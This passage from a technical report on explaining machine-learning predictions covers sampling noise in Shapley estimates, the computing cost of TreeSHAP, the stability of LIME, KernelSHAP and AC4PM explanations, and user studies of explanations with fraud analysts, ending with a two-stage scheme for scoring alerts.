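where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Tossing a coin would get the order wrong 50% of the time, so these estimates are only slightly better.

To reduce reversals to 5%, the gap of 0.5 must equal 1.645 standard deviations of the difference. Each estimate's noise must then fall from 1 to 0.5 / (1.645 × 1.41) = 0.215, which takes about 22 times as many samples (1 / 0.215²). If the original estimates came from ten random orders, the time in the reference case would rise from 99 seconds to 36 minutes.

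The problem gets worse when more features score close to the top one. If five features, rather than one, had exact scores of 4.5, the most important feature would rank first only 29% of the time. Real models often have such close scores. On the German credit data, Goldwasser and Hooker could confirm a median of only one or two places in the ranking, depending on how strict the test was.

### The time TreeSHAP adds to a prediction

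For tree models, TreeSHAP avoids sampling noise, but it can take far longer than the prediction it explains. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, measured this for models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of their network traffic. The table shows how long TreeSHAP took on a PC, with the ratio to the prediction time in brackets. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

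| Records per batch | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 ms (25) | 126 ms (9) | 3.3 ms (12) |
| 10 | 12 ms (216) | 1.3 s (92) | 9.5 ms (20) |
| 100 | 113 ms (1,895) | 13 s (680) | 35 ms (51) |
| 1,000 | 1.1 s (9,197) | 132 s (5,371) | 277 ms (209) |
| 5,000 | 5.6 s (13,026) | 701 s (28,217) | 1.5 s (358) |

The ratios are a poor guide to the delay. For a single record, the random forest had the lowest ratio but the longest delay. The decision tree's ratio was 13,026 because the tree could predict 5,000 records in less than half a millisecond, but each explanation took only about 1.1 milliseconds. An analyst who opens one alert at a time wouldn't notice any of the delays in the first row.

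The forest's delay becomes a problem when a system must explain every prediction. Tolay estimates that explaining all 3.1 million test records would take 120 hours with the forest and 15 minutes with XGBoost. The forest was slower partly because its trees were up to 20 levels deep, compared with eight for XGBoost. Both models caught about 97% of attacks, with false alarm rates of 0.2% for the forest and 0.5% for XGBoost. A team that needs many explanations would therefore lose little accuracy by choosing XGBoost.

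Tolay measured usefulness by how much work a system could save while still explaining the important cases, but did not test whether the explanations helped analysts. Explaining only the records that a model flags as attacks halved the work when attacks made up half of the data, but it left every missed attack unexplained. A lower threshold, set to cover about 95% of missed attacks, saved 15% to 23% of the work. On the original data, where 95% of records were attacks, it saved less than 3%. Attacks are far rarer on most networks. If 1% of records were attacks and XGBoost's rates stayed the same, the same threshold would save about 46%.

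### Different reasons for nearly the same case

Even exact scores can give two nearly identical alerts different reasons. Tolay made small changes to the traffic measurements of 100 records, keeping only changes that left the predicted class the same and moved the model's confidence by at most 0.05. After a typical change, four of XGBoost's top five features remained in the top five, while the other two models usually kept all five. Because the scores were already exact, more computation would not make XGBoost's lists more stable. In all three models, the sizes of the scores also changed more for attacks, which analysts most need to understand, than for harmless traffic.

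Sampling methods can also produce different explanations when run twice on the same case. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, tested this on models that use the events recorded so far to predict the outcome of a case, such as a traffic fine or a sepsis patient's treatment. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP with their own method, AC4PM.

AC4PM collects real and simulated cases that resemble the one it is explaining but receive a different prediction. It then looks for the smallest sets of changed events that account for the difference. Each event in a set of n events scores 1/(1 + n), and an event in several sets keeps its highest score. This gives credit to redundant events. If changing either of two events alone has no effect but changing both reverses the prediction, each scores 1/3, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero.

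Yaacov and colleagues ran each method ten times on ten cases from each of 22 datasets. The table shows the average of their stability index, where 1 means every run gave the same explanation. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets, so the table also compares all three methods on the ten it completed.

| | AC4PM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 22 datasets | 0.88 | 0.67 | – |
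| Neural network, 10 datasets | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost, 22 datasets | 0.88 | 0.87 | – |
| XGBoost, 10 datasets | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.03–681 | 0.04–41 | 0.8–217 |

AC4PM was clearly more stable than LIME for the neural network, but KernelSHAP was the most stable method for XGBoost on the datasets it could handle. KernelSHAP's average for the neural network was low because of three datasets with more than 300 event types, where its stability index was between 0.23 and 0.34.

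AC4PM is stable partly because every run reuses the same training cases, up to about 100,000, and adds only 100 new simulated ones. Yaacov and colleagues also leave comparing its explanations with known correct ones to future work, so the index doesn't show whether an explanation is right.

### Whether better explanations lead to better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight variants of Shapley values that differ in how they replace missing features. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with data on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, the raw data and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They then judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

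No variant reliably made people more accurate than showing no explanation, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest gains or losses. Several variants did make people more confident. Conditional replacement raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and a variant that takes its baselines from cases with a different prediction raised them by 55%. Reviewers who become more confident without becoming more accurate may fail to question a model when it is wrong.

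Standard quality measures, including deletion and insertion tests, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or convincing. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to use. The study didn't test whether these measures predicted accuracy, and no variant clearly changed accuracy, so there was little difference to predict.

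Live fraud systems need responses within milliseconds, so the researchers left out variants that need a causal model or a generative model of realistic inputs, and used trained explainers for the other eight. The explainers' top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run 90% of the time for the best variants, 63% for conditional replacement, and 53% for the variant with the 55% rise in confidence. The two variants that raised confidence most were therefore also the two whose explainers most often gave the wrong top feature, judged by each variant's own definition.

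In an earlier experiment with fraud analysts, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) compared random explanations with those from three real methods (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). One of the three was TreeInterpreter, which computes the decision-tree path scores described above.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught |
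|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| The same, with random explanations | 82.7% | 38.7% |

Random explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts took 31% longer with TreeSHAP than with the score alone. The lower share of fraud caught is worrying, but the stages ran one after another, so the explanations may not be the cause. Differences between methods seem hard to reproduce. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME, but in the later experiment they were faster with LIME.

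The accuracy of an explanation matters more when people have no other information to rely on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained an added peak or valley, which was hard to spot among random wobbles of similar size. A heatmap marked the correct stretch for one of four groups, while for the other three the researchers moved the marking partly off that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 more.

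| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation with 70% overlap was almost useless, though many people who saw one still thought they understood the AI. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, fewer than half of participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly.

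Baer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. In one, wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds.

The fraud analysts could still use the model's score and the transaction data, which may be why random explanations reduced their accuracy so little. An applicant who receives a denial notice is more like Baer's participants, because the listed reasons may be all the applicant knows about the model. None of these experiments varied only the number of samples used to estimate a feature's score, so they don't show how much estimator noise a reviewer can tolerate.

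### Scoring in two stages

A system can give every alert a quick score and save the slow calculation for the cases that need it:

1. Compute a quick score for every alert, such as the two-sided average.
2. Find the gap between the last feature on the reviewer's list and the first one left off. If their order matters, check the gaps between the listed features too.
3. Run a more accurate method if a gap is too small, the scores fail the sum check, or somebody contests the decision.
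4. If the more accurate method can't separate two features either, show them as tied.

An analyst can set the smallest acceptable gap between two features' scores from the errors in a pilot or, for a sampling method, from its confidence intervals. If each score has a typical error of 1 point, the errors are independent, and the exact scores differ by 1.645 × 1.41 = 2.3 points, the estimates will rank the two features in the wrong order about 5% of the time.

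The average time per alert is

quick method's time + share escalated × accurate method's time

In the reference case, the two-sided average takes 20 seconds and KernelSHAP with default settings takes 225. If every alert gets the two-sided average and 5% also get KernelSHAP, the mean time per alert is 20 + 0.05 × 225 ≈ 31 seconds. For 1,000 alerts a day, that is about 9 hours of computing, compared with 63 if every alert got KernelSHAP alone. If the quick method is a sampling method and the escalated 5% get 22 times as many samples, the mean time is 1 + 0.05 × 22 = 2.1 times the quick method's time.

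The share of alerts escalated could be much higher than 5% if many features have similar scores. At 25%, the average time per alert in the reference case would be 76 seconds, about a third of the time needed to run KernelSHAP on every alert. Each escalated alert would still take 245 seconds, so the system should start the second stage before a reviewer opens the case. A larger background sample adds to this wait. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021), increasing the sample from 600 to 4,000 rows made one SHAP explanation of a decision tree take seven times as long.

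The second stage has to be more accurate than the first, and with few samples it may not be. *Selective Explanations* finds doubtful cases by training 20 explainers with different random seeds and measuring how much their scores differ, or by training another model to predict the error. On two of its four datasets, replacing the doubtful scores with sampled estimates increased the average error because the estimates were too noisy. Taking a weighted average of the two sets of scores reduced the error on all four.

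Wrong scores can also pass these checks. The earlier leave-one-out scores that gave the default no credit passed the sum check and had a wide gap between the second-ranked and third-ranked features. Sending a random 1% of the remaining alerts to the second stage would show how often this happens. In the reference case, this adds about 2 seconds to the average time per alert.
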